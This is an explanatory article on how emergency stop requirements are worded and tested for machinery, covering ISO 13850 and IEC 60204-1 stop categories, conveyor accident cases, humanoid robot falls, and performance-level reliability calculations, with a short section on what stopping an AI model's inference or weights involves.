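# How emergency stop requirements are defined and verified for machinery, telecommunications, power grids and AI

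## What an emergency stop requirement says and how it can be checked

An emergency stop is a function that a person starts with a single action to avert or reduce a hazard by stopping a machine or process. On factory machines, the control is usually a red button on a yellow background. Emergency switching off is a separate function that cuts the electrical supply to remove an electrical hazard, such as shock, rather than to stop dangerous movement. Machinery safety rules have required emergency stops for decades. Telecommunications rules and power grid codes contain comparable duties to halt a transmitter or disconnect a generator, and lawmakers have begun to write such duties for AI models.

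A short emergency stop requirement can leave a lot unspecified, as an accident on a belt conveyor with a stop button nearby shows. In February 2019 a worker at a tile factory in Colchester, England, was removing sand from inside a conveyor when the machine caught his glove and pulled in his hand and arm. According to HSM's *Tile manufacturer employee seriously injured* (2020), a trade-press account of the court case, the building's emergency stop button was out of order. The control panel was in a different building, and a colleague ran there to warn its operator. The worker's left arm was broken in three places.

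That conveyor satisfied the literal wording of "it must have an emergency stop". The wording does not require that the button work, that anyone be able to reach it, or that the belt stop within a given time.

### Six questions

Six questions help identify what such a sentence leaves unspecified. They apply to a transmitter, a generator or an AI model as well as to a conveyor.

**Who or what may trigger the stop?** The person in danger often cannot reach the button. When a conveyor on an egg farm caught a worker's clothing in 2024, a colleague pressed the emergency stop, according to *Egg farm fined after worker trapped in running conveyor machinery* from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. An engineer whose arm was caught in a conveyor during a night shift in Merseyside had no colleague nearby and no button in the area. He waved at a security camera, but nobody came, and he freed his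 arm himself after 40 seconds, according to HSE's *Manufacturer fined after worker suffers life-changing injuries in conveyor incident*. *Unguarded conveyors with adjacent travelways*, from the US mine safety agency MSHA, requires that a person who falls on or against the belt be able to stop it readily, or that the mine put up railings.

**What state must result?** The aim is a safe state, in which the stopped system no longer creates the hazard. Cutting all power does not always achieve this. For example, a magnetic clamp may release the part it holds when it loses power. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops (ISO 13850), therefore requires hazardous movements to stop "in an appropriate manner". The designer chooses the braking rate, the shutdown sequence and the stop category, which determines whether power goes off immediately or only after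 the machine has stopped.

How soon a machine stops depends on how long someone takes to reach the control and how long the machine then takes to halt. MSHA's *Accident Report* on a death at a coal site describes a miner who fell down a chute onto a moving belt, which carried him to a second fall of about 60 feet. Two co-workers had to run down several flights of stairs before they could pull the stop cord. Rules on where controls are placed shorten the time needed to reach them. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Pulp, paper, and paperboard mills* requires a stop cable along the whole belt, or buttons within 10 feet of each work station. The Washington Administrative Code's *Provide emergency stops on conveyors* (2015) instead requires the conveyor to stop "a safe distance from the hazard", but gives no figure for that distance.

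**Which equipment or copies does the stop reach?** Machinery engineers call the machines or machine parts that one emergency stop device acts on its span of control. ISO makes the whole machine the default span, but allows smaller ones where stopping all linked machinery could create new hazards or disrupt production needlessly. The European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), extends the stop to all related equipment whose continued operation may be dangerous. For software, the question includes which copies are stopped, since the same program can run on many computers at once.

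**How often may it fail?** Both ISO and the European Union require the emergency stop function to be available and operational at all times, which no finite number of trials can establish. *Improve Conveyor Safety with Emergency Stop Switches*, a page by the conveyor equipment company Martin Engineering, reports that a 1995 MSHA study of 1,100 conveyor systems found a switch failure rate of 2 percent. The causes included spilled material around the switch, slack or broken cords and seized bearings. A requirement can instead set a finite standard, such as a performance level, which is a grade from a to e for how reliably a safety function must work.

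**Who may restart?** A stop protects a trapped worker only until someone starts the machine again. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Conveyors* (2014), a rule for US construction sites, requires a conveyor to stay stopped until someone resets the switch that stopped it. The previous edition of the international standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), was stricter and allowed only a person at the place where the stop began to reset it. If someone had pulled a stop rope, the instructions had to call for an inspection along its whole length before the reset. Washington State also forbids commands from another location that override the local control.

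### A vague sentence and an exact one

A requirement is testable when two independent testers would reach the same verdict from its text. Software engineers have long used a similar idea. Bail (2008), in *Correlation of Types of Requirements to Verification Methods*, cites criteria from the engineering association IEEE that a requirement should have only one interpretation and a finite, cost-effective process for showing that a product meets it. The *Checklist* from POSOMAS, a software development method, calls for a clear pass/fail criterion that someone can apply by inspection, analysis, demonstration or test.

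The European machinery regulation has a vague requirement. An emergency stop device must "stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks". The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard for Walk-Behind Power Lawn Mowers* (2015), first issued in 1979, sets an exact limit. The blade must come to "a complete stop within 3.0 seconds after release of the control". The mower control is not strictly an emergency stop, because the user has to hold it continuously and the blade stops when the user lets go. The mower rule still covers most of the same questions. The table compares the two rules, including the provisions around each quoted sentence.

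| Question | European Union, machinery | Consumer Product Safety Commission, mowers |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what may trigger it? | Anyone who can reach a visible and "quickly accessible" device | The operator, by letting go |
| What state must result? | The hazardous process stops, with no additional risks | The blade no longer turns in its normal direction |
| How soon? | "As quickly as possible" | Within 3.0 seconds |
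| What does it reach? | The machine, and related equipment that may be dangerous | The blade of that mower |
| How often may it fail? | It must work at all times; no failure rate | No failure rate |
| Who may restart? | Releasing the device may only permit a restart, never cause one | The operator, by a second manual action |

A single text can include some requirements that are testable and leave other questions open. If a press takes a second and a half to stop, one tester might compare it with the best brake on the market and fail it, while another might consider what this press can withstand and pass it. The European sentence doesn't specify which comparison to use. The same regulation's rule on restarting is testable, because a tester can release the button and watch whether the machine moves. The mower standard is precise about time but doesn't specify how often the control may fail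 over the mower's life.

Even a 3.0-second limit needs further definition before two laboratories will agree on whether a mower meets it. The standard requires the mower to run at maximum speed for at least six minutes immediately before the test, and the blade must be at maximum speed when the control is released. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Engineering Test Manual* (1985), the regulator's own laboratory procedure, specifies the remaining details. Technicians paint the underside of the blade with aluminium paint so that instruments can detect it, clamp the mower to a stand, and fasten a small switch to the handle. The switch must respond within a quarter of an inch of the control's travel, which determines when timing starts. They then take ten measurements, using equipment that the manual requires to be precise enough "to withstand the scrutiny of possible legal actions".

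The Commission could set a single stopping time because it was regulating one kind of product. European legislators were writing rules that covered presses, cranes, packaging lines and robots, so any single stopping time would have been dangerously long for some machines and physically impossible for others.

### Laws, standards and harmonised standards

A technical standard is a specification that experts agree on through a standards body. Unlike a law, it is not binding by itself. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies. It publishes a standard only if at least 75 percent of the member bodies that vote approve it.

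A standard gains legal force when a law adopts it. American regulators often adopt standards by reference. For example, the pulp and paper rule requires stop cables and buttons "in accordance with American National Standard B20.1—1957", and in July 2026 the rule still named that edition. Adoption by reference gives certainty but risks binding employers to an old document.

Under European law, the European Commission can ask a European standards organisation to write a harmonised standard for a law's requirements. The Commission assesses the standard and publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a machine that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. A maker can choose another technical solution, but then has to demonstrate without that presumption that the machine meets the law. If no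 suitable harmonised standard is produced, the Commission can under certain conditions issue common specifications, which have the same effect.

A vague law can therefore work fairly well if there are exact standards beneath it. ISO 13850 is only a middle layer, since it also uses the vague phrase "an appropriate manner". The standards below it, for particular machines, contain the detailed requirements and take precedence where they differ from the general ones. ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, also publish guidance on wording documents so that others can assess conformity against them, in *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2009) and a new edition (ISO/IEC, 2026).

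### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a product meets its specification, while validation means checking that a product meeting the specification serves its purpose. Timing how long a mower blade takes to stop, to see whether it meets the 3.0-second limit, is verification. The mower standard's purpose was to prevent injuries, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission made a prediction about this that could be checked against later data. It estimated that mower blades injured about 77,000 people a year in the United States, and expected the standard to prevent or lessen about 60,000 of those injuries. It also calculated that about 6,800 of some 7,300 yearly finger amputations would not have happened if all mowers had complied in 1977. These figures were forecasts for the whole standard, including its foot shields, so they do not show that three seconds was the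 right limit.

The two checks can give different results. A tester who verified the Colchester conveyor against the sentence "it must have an emergency stop" could have passed it after seeing the stop on the wall, without testing it.

### Ways to establish compliance

In a conformity assessment, a maker or an outside body establishes that a product meets a requirement. The lightest form is self-declaration, in which the maker does the assessment and nobody else checks it before sale. This is the normal route in Europe for machinery outside the regulation's list of higher-risk categories. American mower makers also certify their own products, according to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Power Lawn Mowers Walk Behind*. The rule, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Certification testing* (2026), allows them to test every mower or rely on "a reasonable testing program".

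In a type test, a laboratory tests a sample to represent all units of the same design. This is cheap for mass-produced goods, but the result covers only what the laboratory examined. A US rule on grain conveyors, reproduced by FindLaw, requires motors and controls exposed to grain dust to be of a type approved by a recognised laboratory for such locations. For the emergency stop itself, it requires only "readily accessible stop controls".

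In outside certification, an independent body decides whether a product meets the requirement. In Europe these are notified bodies, which may not design, make, sell or maintain the products they assess. They may examine a product type, approve the maker's quality system or verify individual units. The European Union makes their involvement compulsory for machinery with a serious inherent risk if a further condition applies, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. For other high-risk categories, makers may declare conformity themselves only if they follow harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the relevant requirements. The law therefore relies more on outside judgement where the available standards or specifications are less exact. International standards usually don't specify who should check, because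 ISO lets its committees add conformity assessment requirements only in a separate document or part.

These checks can all be done before a machine reaches its user. A field test examines installed equipment in its working conditions, as pressing the Colchester button would have done. European law requires designs that let users test safety functions, where applicable. Under the 2006 edition of ISO 13850, designers were to consider periodic testing for stops that people rarely use.

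Periodic inspection repeats the check over the life of the equipment, but what it finds depends on what the inspectors look for. At the Merseyside plant, someone had cut a hole in the conveyor casing years before the accident so that workers could clear blockages while the belt ran. Routine inspections, management walkarounds and audits all missed it. An HSE investigation after the accident exposed the hole and ended in a £160,000 fine in September 2026. The company has since fitted a guard and an emergency stop. Such investigations need evidence, and the European regulation requires makers to build control systems that log interventions and safety software versions and keep the log for five years.

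### Models, weights and inference

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a very large set of stored numbers, called the model weights. A developer sets these numbers by training the model on data, which takes months on thousands of specialised chips for the largest models. Running the trained model to produce outputs is called inference. A company serving millions of users runs many copies of the weights at once, often in several data centres, and some developers publish their weights so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. Switching off a computer ends the inference on it but leaves the stored weights intact, and the model can run again from any copy. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models, and laws usually define them by the amount or cost of the computation used in training. Legislation such as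 the AI Kill Switch Act has to specify whether a stop applies to training, inference or every copy of the weights.

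## What counts as stopped in machinery standards

The definition of an emergency stop in ISO 13850 covers hazards to people and damage to machinery or work in progress. It requires a single human action as the trigger but does not mention stopping. The standard's design requirements add that, after someone presses the button, hazardous movements and operations must stop without creating further hazards or needing further human intervention. The function may also do more than stop the machine, such as reversing a movement.

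Anyone testing a machine against this text needs to know whether "stopped" means motionless, unpowered or both. Most of the answer is in a companion standard, IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines. IEC revised the emergency stop provisions, among others, for the sixth edition (IEC, 2016) and published *Amendment 1* in 2021.

### Three editions of ISO 13850

ISO published the first edition in 1996 and based it on a European standard from 1992, EN 418. The definition has hardly changed since, but the requirements have. The 1996 edition required "the operation of the machine" to stop. The 2006 edition narrowed this to hazardous movements and operations, so a cooling fan, for example, may keep running. It also required the function to be available at all times and the device to latch mechanically, so that a catch holds the pressed button in.

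One of the 2006 changes made the requirement for stop ropes harder to test. Under the 1996 edition, a rope that broke or came loose had to trigger the stop automatically, with an allowance for places where this was difficult to arrange, such as open-cast mines. A tester could cut the rope and check whether the machine stopped. The 2006 edition requires only "measures" to avoid hazards from a broken rope and no longer specifies what must happen when the rope breaks, although it refers designers to a general rule that a faulty device must favour the stop command.

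The third edition of ISO's *Safety of machinery. Emergency stop function. Principles for design* (2015) added a definition of the span of control and sections on accidental activation and portable control stations. ISO confirmed it unchanged in December 2020 and began another periodic review in October 2025. The edition is still current, and BSI, the British standards body, lists it in its catalogue as "Current, Under Review".

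### Other ways to stop a machine

A normal stop is the ordinary way to end work. IEC 60204-1 lets the designer choose any stop category for it and requires it to override only the related start functions, whereas an emergency stop overrides everything. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety firm, reports that the new edition of ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, requires a safety function for the normal stop, in line with European machinery law. The standard covers normal, operational and emergency stops in separate clauses (ISO, 2025). An operational stop holds the machine still with the power on so that work can resume quickly.

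A protective stop starts automatically when a sensor or switch detects a dangerous situation, such as a person crossing a light beam or opening a gate. ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, a page from a manual for ABB robot controllers, lists separate inputs for the two functions, and each input can start a stop of category 0 or category 1. A robot arm may therefore come to rest in the same way after either kind of stop, so an inspector has to find out what triggered the stop to know which kind it was.

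Emergency switching off addresses electrical hazards. IEC 60204-1 recommends it where only distance or an obstacle keeps people away from live conductors, or where electricity could cause other harm. Electromechanical switches cut the incoming supply, so every motor on that supply loses power immediately. If a machine cannot tolerate this, the designer may have to protect people from the conductors in another way that makes emergency switching off unnecessary. The guide to related standards in IEC (2016) also separates the two functions, with one standard for emergency stop devices and another for emergency switching off devices.

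### The three stop categories

The stop categories in IEC 60204-1 describe the order in which a machine stops moving and its actuators lose power. Actuators are the motors, cylinders and similar parts that move the machine.

- **Category 0:** the control system removes power from the actuators immediately. The machine then coasts, or a mechanical brake slows it, until it comes to rest.
- **Category 1:** the control system slows the machine while the actuators still have power. It removes the power once the machine is at rest.
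- **Category 2:** the control system slows the machine in the same way, but leaves the actuators powered after it has come to rest.

Under IEC 60204-1, removing power can mean removing only the power that produces torque or force, without disconnecting the supply cable. Designers may do this electronically or by declutching the motor. Parts of the electrical cabinet can therefore remain live after a correct emergency stop. Someone receiving a shock from a bare conductor needs emergency switching off, because pressing the emergency stop might not help.

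All three editions of ISO 13850 provide for only categories 0 and 1. Both leave the actuators unable to drive the machine, which matters if someone then reaches in to free a trapped colleague. In a category 2 stop, the control system holds a powered motor at standstill, so a fault in that system could set the motor moving again.

IEC 60204-1 makes an exception where removing power would create additional risks. The designer may then keep the actuators powered after a controlled stop, which amounts to category 2 with monitoring. The machine must monitor its own standstill and, if it detects a failure, remove the power "without creating a hazardous situation". The designer therefore still has to plan for a loss of power, for example by fitting a brake that can take over the load. A machine that depends entirely on its motors to stay in place would not satisfy the rule.

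### A spinning saw

Removing power immediately can be more dangerous than braking first. Suppose a circular saw blade turns at 3,000 revolutions per minute and takes 60 seconds to coast to rest, but its electronic motor drive can brake it in 3 seconds. If the blade slows at a steady rate, it makes about 1,500 more turns after a category 0 stop, which removes power immediately, and about 75 after a category 1 stop, which removes power only after the drive has braked the blade.

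The faster stop depends on more equipment. If the drive fails while braking, the blade coasts. If the control system is waiting for the blade to stop before it cuts the power, and the blade never does, the motor may stay powered, so designers commonly add a timer that cuts the power after a set delay. They can also fit a spring-applied brake that closes when power is lost, which makes a category 0 stop quick without relying on the drive. Hoists need this kind of brake because a suspended load could otherwise fall when the motor loses power.

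ISO and the IEC leave the choice between categories 0 and 1 to the risk assessment, in which the maker analyzes what could go wrong, how likely it is and how badly it could hurt someone. A tester can identify which category a saw uses by measuring when the motor loses power, but must review the maker's reasoning to judge whether that category was the right one.

### Priority, latching and reset

The emergency stop overrides all other functions in every operating mode, including maintenance and set-up. It must still leave other protective functions working; ISO's examples are fire suppression and the release of trapped people. A brake may need to stay powered for the same reason.

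ISO also requires a design that lets people press the button without first considering the consequences. A worker who thinks stopping the machine might ruin a batch or injure someone else may hesitate. The designer therefore has to work out in advance what a stop will do at every point in the machine's cycle.

Once someone has pressed the device, the stop command must last until a person resets the device. The 2006 edition requires direct opening action, in which the movement of the button forces the electrical contacts apart through rigid parts, without relying on a spring. If the device develops a fault, sending the stop command takes priority over latching. The 1996 edition forbids a device that can latch without also sending the stop command. A tester can check this by pressing the button slowly and seeing whether it ever latches while the machine is still running.

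IEC 60204-1 requires an emergency stop to be reset at the device that gave the command. The machine must stay stopped until someone has reset every activated device, so if two workers at opposite ends of a machine both press a button, both buttons must be reset. Someone then has to start the machine with a separate action.

Latching an emergency stop button does not replace isolating the machine before repairs. According to a note in the 2015 edition of ISO 13850, the emergency stop does not count as a measure against unexpected start-up. Another worker could release the button while a mechanic is inside the machine, so IEC refers to a separate standard, ISO 14118, for preventing unexpected start-up.

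### Colour, placement and span of control

The part of an emergency stop device that a person presses or pulls must be red, and any background must be yellow as far as practicable. ISO accepts mushroom-shaped buttons, ropes, wires, bars, handles and, in some applications, foot pedals without a cover. The designer must put a device at each operator control station unless the risk assessment shows it is unnecessary, and at any other place the assessment identifies. The regular operator and anyone else who may need the device must be able to operate it easily.

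People may pull an emergency stop rope in unexpected directions. Where someone is likely to pull along the rope's length, a pull in either direction has to trigger the stop. The person resetting the rope switch should be able to see the whole rope from the switch. Designers may put a raised collar, called a shroud, around a button to prevent accidental activation, but such measures should not make the button harder to reach.

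If the designer divides a machine into several spans of control, which may overlap, ISO requires each span to be clearly defined and identifiable, and workers must be able to associate each device with the hazard it stops. The designer has to consider which parts of the machine are visible from the device and whether a person there could recognise danger by sight, sound or smell.

### Why an emergency stop cannot replace a guard

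Designers must first remove hazards where they can, then put guards or sensors around those that remain. The 1996 edition called the emergency stop a "backup measure", and the two later editions call it a complementary protective measure. All three editions forbid using it as a substitute for safeguards.

A diagram in the 1996 edition of ISO's emergency stop standard shows a timeline that begins when a person becomes aware that an emergency stop is necessary. The stop function begins only when that person operates the device. The time spent noticing the danger and reaching the button is outside the function, so better brakes cannot shorten it. On a conveyor moving at 1.5 metres per second, a two-second delay carries a trapped hand 3 metres. If the belt then takes one second to slow steadily to rest, the hand travels another 0.75 metres. A fixed guard would prevent this by keeping the hand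 off the belt.

### Which requirements an outsider could test

The table scores the general rules in ISO 13850 and IEC 60204-1 for testability. Performance levels separately address how often the emergency stop function may fail.

| Question | General rule | Would two testers agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One human action on a red device | Yes for the device, less so for where extra devices belong |
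| End state | Hazardous movement has ceased and the actuators have no power, with the monitored exception | Yes for motion and power, but "no other hazards" needs judgement |
| Time | "As quickly as practicable" | No |
| Reach | The whole machine, unless the designer defines smaller spans | Yes for what each device stops, but not for whether the spans are right |
| Restart | Manual reset, then a separate start | Yes |

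The stopping time requirement is the weakest, because testers can measure how long a machine takes to stop but neither general standard sets a limit to compare it with. The limit has to come from the maker's risk assessment or from a standard for that type of machine. If no such standard sets one, the maker in effect chooses the limit its own machine is tested against.

Protective stops are easier to judge than emergency stops because their stopping time determines how far from the hazard a person must be detected. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) describes how ISO 13855 calculates a safe separation from the speed of approach and the time needed to reach a safe state. If a person walks towards a machine at 1.6 metres per second and the machine takes half a second to stop, a sensor has to detect that person at least 0.8 metres from the hazard, before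 any extra allowances. If the machine takes longer to stop, the sensor has to detect the person further away. An emergency stop has no equivalent calculation, since the person in danger may already be touching the machine when someone presses the button.

### Machines that stopping would not make safer

ISO 13850 exempts hand-held and hand-operated machines, as well as machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The European machinery regulation has a similar exemption, which applies when an emergency stop would not shorten the stopping time or would not allow the special measures needed to deal with the risk.

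A tester can check the first ground by timing the normal stop and comparing it with the fastest stop the machine can make. The second depends on the hazard. Stopping a stirrer in a chemical tank, for example, might let a reaction overheat, and the operators might need to add coolant instead. The exemption makes sense there, but it lets a maker omit the emergency stop button based on its own analysis. An outsider would need to examine that analysis to tell whether a machine without the button is exempt or non-compliant.

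### Radio controls that lose their signal

Crane operators and others who control machines by radio may carry the emergency stop with them. The stop function must be available at all times, but a flat battery or a steel wall can cut off the signal. IEC 60204-1 therefore requires the system to check, continuously or at suitable intervals, that the handset can still control the machine. The system must warn the operator if a weakening signal threatens that control, and stop the machine automatically if control is lost for longer than a set time.

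That automatic stop falls outside the ISO definition of an emergency stop because no human action starts it. It can still prevent the same accident, and for a remote machine it may matter more than the emergency stop. The risk assessment determines how long the signal may be absent. A short limit would stop the machine at every brief interruption, while a long one would let a crane keep moving with nobody in control. The machine may also need to reach a predetermined state before it stops, for example by moving a load away from people.

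When the signal returns, the machine must not restart by itself, and reconnecting must not cancel an earlier emergency stop. IEC 60204-1 also forbids makers from relying on a portable radio handset as the only means of emergency stop. Somebody near the machine may not have the handset, or may pick up an inactive one whose red button does nothing. Designers therefore have to prevent people from confusing active devices with inactive ones.

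### Linked production lines

On a production line, it can be hard to decide where one machine ends and the next begins. Stopping the whole line can also create new hazards or needlessly interrupt production, which are ISO's two grounds for a smaller span of control. For example, if an oven feeds a conveyor, stopping only the conveyor may leave goods burning in the oven, while stopping the oven's extraction fan may fill the building with smoke.

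Avoiding lost production is a more debatable reason to limit a button's span of control, meaning the machinery it stops. Makers can weigh lost output against the simplicity of having every button stop everything. Smaller spans may also improve safety, because workers may hesitate to press a button that halts an entire factory. But a worker who runs to the nearest button may find that it controls the wrong section. Testers can press each button and check the result against the marked span, but they can't determine by measurement how much lost production justifies a smaller span.

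### Humanoid robots that fall when the power goes off

A two-legged robot has no obvious safe state to stop in. *Beyond the Collision*, a trade-press article in Machine Design, warns that cutting power to a humanoid's motors can cause a fall more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. Prather and Keller, who wrote their report with an IEEE study group, point out that a humanoid may topple even with every joint braked and unpowered, which is a conventional safe state for a robot arm bolted to the floor.

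According to the study group, current humanoids average 163 centimetres in height and 66 kilograms in weight. If the centre of mass is at about half that height, a fall releases roughly 500 joules, about as much as a 50-kilogram sack dropped from one metre. Most of these robots have hard shells, and one could fall on a small child or an elderly person.

None of the three stop categories easily fits a robot that must keep its balance to stay upright. A category 0 stop may make the robot fall where it stands. In a category 1 stop, the robot could kneel or sit before power is removed, but it would need working balance control to do so, possibly during the fault that led someone to press the button. It might also have to take a step or swing an arm to stay upright, and Prather and Keller note that such movements can create new hazards. Under the IEC exception for powered standstill, the robot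 could remain standing by constantly making small corrections. If its balance control then failed, removing the power would cause the fall that the exception is meant to prevent.

Prather and Keller suggest making the fall itself less dangerous. When a person comes near, the robot could put both feet on the ground, stop stepping and adopt a pose from which it would fall away from that person if someone pressed the emergency stop. The zone that triggers this behaviour could have a radius equal to the robot's height, with its shape adjusted for speed and direction. They offer this as an illustration, not a requirement. It would work best with one person nearby, since a robot with people on every side has no safe direction to fall.

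A laboratory could test the idea by pushing the robot repeatedly and recording whether it falls in the intended direction. The study group also outlines a fall recovery test that would measure recovery time, success rate, impact forces and the final pose. But when the group reported in September 2025, no standard procedure existed for validating a balance safety function. Success depends on the robot's posture and surroundings as well as on whether a component fails, so a good result on a flat laboratory floor may not carry over to a cluttered warehouse.

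Beijing Daily's *From "Each in Its Own Terms" to "Comparable by One Ruler"* (2026) reports that China's first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on 1 April 2027. They recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people and require the robot to update its information about its own body at least 200 times a second. These limits could make a fall less likely or less violent, but they don't specify what the robot should do when someone presses stop.

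An international safety standard for self-balancing robots is further off. BSI explains that the existing standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, and ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of robots that move around. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, would fill this gap. It was a working draft in June 2025, and by mid-2026 it had become a committee draft, an early stage at which committee members comment on the text. The draft, ISO's *Robotics*, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power".

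It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. For robots elsewhere, ISO refers readers to other standards such as ISO 13482, on personal care robots. That standard requires designers to minimise the risk of overturning and falling, but the stability tests it refers to are for wheelchairs.

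## How reliable a machine's stop must be and who certifies it

Any emergency stop can fail, so machine builders design to a target failure rate, using ISO 13849-1, the international standard for the safety-related parts of control systems. The rate covers everything ISO counts as emergency stop equipment, from the device a person presses, through the logic, to the parts that cut the power.

### Performance levels

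Performance levels are based only on dangerous failures, which leave the stop unable to halt the machine. For example, if a contact inside the button welds shut, the machine keeps running normally and nobody notices the fault until someone needs to stop it. A safe failure, such as a broken wire that halts the machine, interrupts production but does not disable the stop.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Average time between them, in years of continuous running |
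|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | 1 to 11 |
| b | 3 to 10 | 11 to 38 |
| c | 1 to 3 | 38 to 114 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 114 to 1,140 |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1,140 to 11,400 |

The designer first decides which level a safety function needs. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) explains the standard's method, a decision tree called a risk graph. The designer judges whether an injury would be slight or serious, whether people are exposed to the hazard rarely or often, and whether they could get out of the way. "Often" means more than once every 15 minutes, or for more than a twentieth of the operating time.

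A paper-cutting guillotine requires level e because the knife could amputate a hand, the operator reaches under it in every cycle, and it drops too fast to avoid. The designer may lower the level by one if a hazardous event is unlikely, for instance because comparable machines have had few accidents, and only minor ones. The level must not fall below that of the comparable machines, however, since that level may be the reason for their good record. This rules out a reduction for the guillotine.

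The 2015 edition of ISO 13850 requires emergency stops to meet at least performance level c, even if the risk graph gives a lower level. Emergency stops are complementary measures, which by definition did not call for a particular level. But Hauke and colleagues point out that people rely on emergency stops when guards have failed or someone has defeated the guards, so the stops have to work then.

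Level c still permits a fairly simple circuit. ISO 13849-1 sorts circuits into five categories by how they behave when a part fails. Categories B and 1 use a single chain of parts, called a channel, so one fault can disable the stop. Category B reaches level b at most. Category 1 can reach level c because it uses components that have a good record in similar applications or that the maker has verified as suitable for safety. Category 2 adds automatic testing of the channel and can reach level d. Categories 3 and 4 keep the stop working after any single fault, usually with two channels, and can reach level e.

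An emergency stop can therefore meet the minimum even though one broken part would disable it without warning.

### From a switch to a performance level

Suppose a cutting machine runs 16 hours a day, 250 days a year. Its contactor, the heavy-duty relay that switches the motor, operates 20 times an hour, or 80,000 times a year. The operator presses the emergency stop once each working day to check it, or 250 times a year.

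Makers of switches and relays often give their reliability as a B10D value, the number of operations by which 10 percent of units have failed dangerously. steute's *Ex command device*, a German switchgear maker's data sheet, gives 100,000 for an emergency stop button. The following formula converts this into a mean time to dangerous failure:

Mean time in years = B10D ÷ (0.1 × operations per year)

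The formula includes the factor of 0.1 because, at a constant failure rate, a tenth of the units fail in about a tenth of the mean time. For the button, the result is 100,000 ÷ (0.1 × 250), or 4,000 years. This means that about one in 4,000 such buttons would fail dangerously each year during their service life, which steute limits to 20 years.

Assume the contactor has a B10D of 1.3 million, which gives 162.5 years, and that the relay containing the logic has a mean time of 150 years. A channel fails if either part fails, so their failure rates add up:

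1/162.5 + 1/150 = 1/78

A mean time to dangerous failure of 78 years, or about 683,000 hours, corresponds to a rate of 1.46 dangerous failures per million hours. The button adds 0.03, and the total of 1.49 falls within level c.

Adding a second relay and a second contactor lets either channel stop the motor. A shared cause, such as a voltage surge, can still disable both channels. If 2 percent of failures have a shared cause, this contributes 0.02 × 1.46, or about 0.03, failures per million hours.

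The other way is for one channel to fail unnoticed and the second to fail later. Let λ be the hourly failure rate of one channel, DC the share of failures that the circuit detects, and T the service life in hours. Either channel can fail first, so undetected first failures occur at a rate of 2λ(1 − DC). On average, half the service life then remains for the second channel to fail, at a rate of λ. The combined rate is approximately:

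λ² × (1 − DC) × T

With a 20-year life and 60 percent of failures detected, the calculation gives a rate of 0.15 per million hours. Raising detection to 90 percent reduces the rate to about 0.04. The calculation assumes that a detected fault keeps the machine stopped until someone repairs it.

| Design | Dangerous failures per million hours | Level by failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1.49 | c |
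| Two channels, 60 percent of faults detected | 0.21 | d |
| Two channels, 90 percent of faults detected | 0.095 | e |

The last design meets the failure rate for level e, but that alone does not qualify it. Both channels depend on the same button, and if its mechanism jams, neither receives the signal. A designer may claim a fault exclusion, arguing that such a jam is too improbable to count. Hauke and colleagues note that fault exclusions are possible for the contacts and mechanical action of emergency stop devices, but may be valid only for lower levels. The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) guide *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) adds that no part of the system may reach level e on fault exclusions alone.

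An outsider checking the result would also need to know which parts the designer counted. Hauke and colleagues describe a large machine with 20 emergency stop buttons and 50 drives. A person presses only one button and is in danger from only some of the drives, so the calculation includes one button, the logic and the drives that endanger someone at the worst location, three in their example. If each drive had 0.03 dangerous failures per million hours, three drives would contribute 0.09 and all 50 would contribute 1.5. The same machine's rating could therefore differ by two levels depending on how the designer defined the stop function. Counting only the nearby drives is reasonable, but a reviewer needs the floor plan as well as the circuit diagram to check which drives those are.

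### What a failure rate means in use

At one dangerous failure per million hours, the boundary between levels c and d, 10,000 machines running all year would have about 88 dangerous failures:

10,000 machines × 8,760 hours ÷ 1,000,000 = 87.6

How long a fault lasts depends on how often someone tests the stop. If only a yearly test reveals faults, each goes unnoticed for six months on average. Each stop is then unavailable about 0.4 percent of the time, so at any given moment about 44 of the 10,000 machines have a stop that would not work.

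Most of those faults would never hurt anyone, because nobody would need the stop before the next test. If each machine had one emergency every five years, the fleet would have 2,000 emergencies a year, and the stop would fail in about nine of them. Monthly tests would cut those failures to fewer than one a year. Cheap monthly tests can therefore achieve as much as an expensive redesign of the circuit, provided people keep doing them.

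ISO 13849-1 doesn't quite fit a rarely used stop. According to DGUV, it covers safety functions needed more than once a year and refers designers to the IEC 61508 series for those needed less often. For these rarely used functions, IEC 61508 grades the probability of failure when the function is needed, which corresponds to the 0.4 percent above. Calculating that probability from an hourly failure rate also requires a test interval.

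ISO 13849-1 requires a Category 2 circuit to test itself either at least 100 times as often as people need its function, or at the moment they need it and fast enough to prevent harm. If people need a stop once a year, two automatic tests a week would be enough.

### Failures that the calculation leaves out

Failure rates describe parts that break at random. Systematic failures come from mistakes in the specification, design, software or maintenance, and they can affect every machine of the same design at once. Hauke and colleagues warn that even the best failure rates don't help if the designer has overlooked something fundamental. In their example, two standard industrial controllers back each other up. They count as two channels in the calculation, but an overvoltage in a shared power supply can disable both.

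Infrequent use can cause failures. When valves stay in one position for a long time, fine dirt may settle in hydraulic valves and the seals of pneumatic valves may swell. Either type may then stick when someone presses the stop. The remedy is a strong return spring and regular switching, for example at intervals of less than eight hours.

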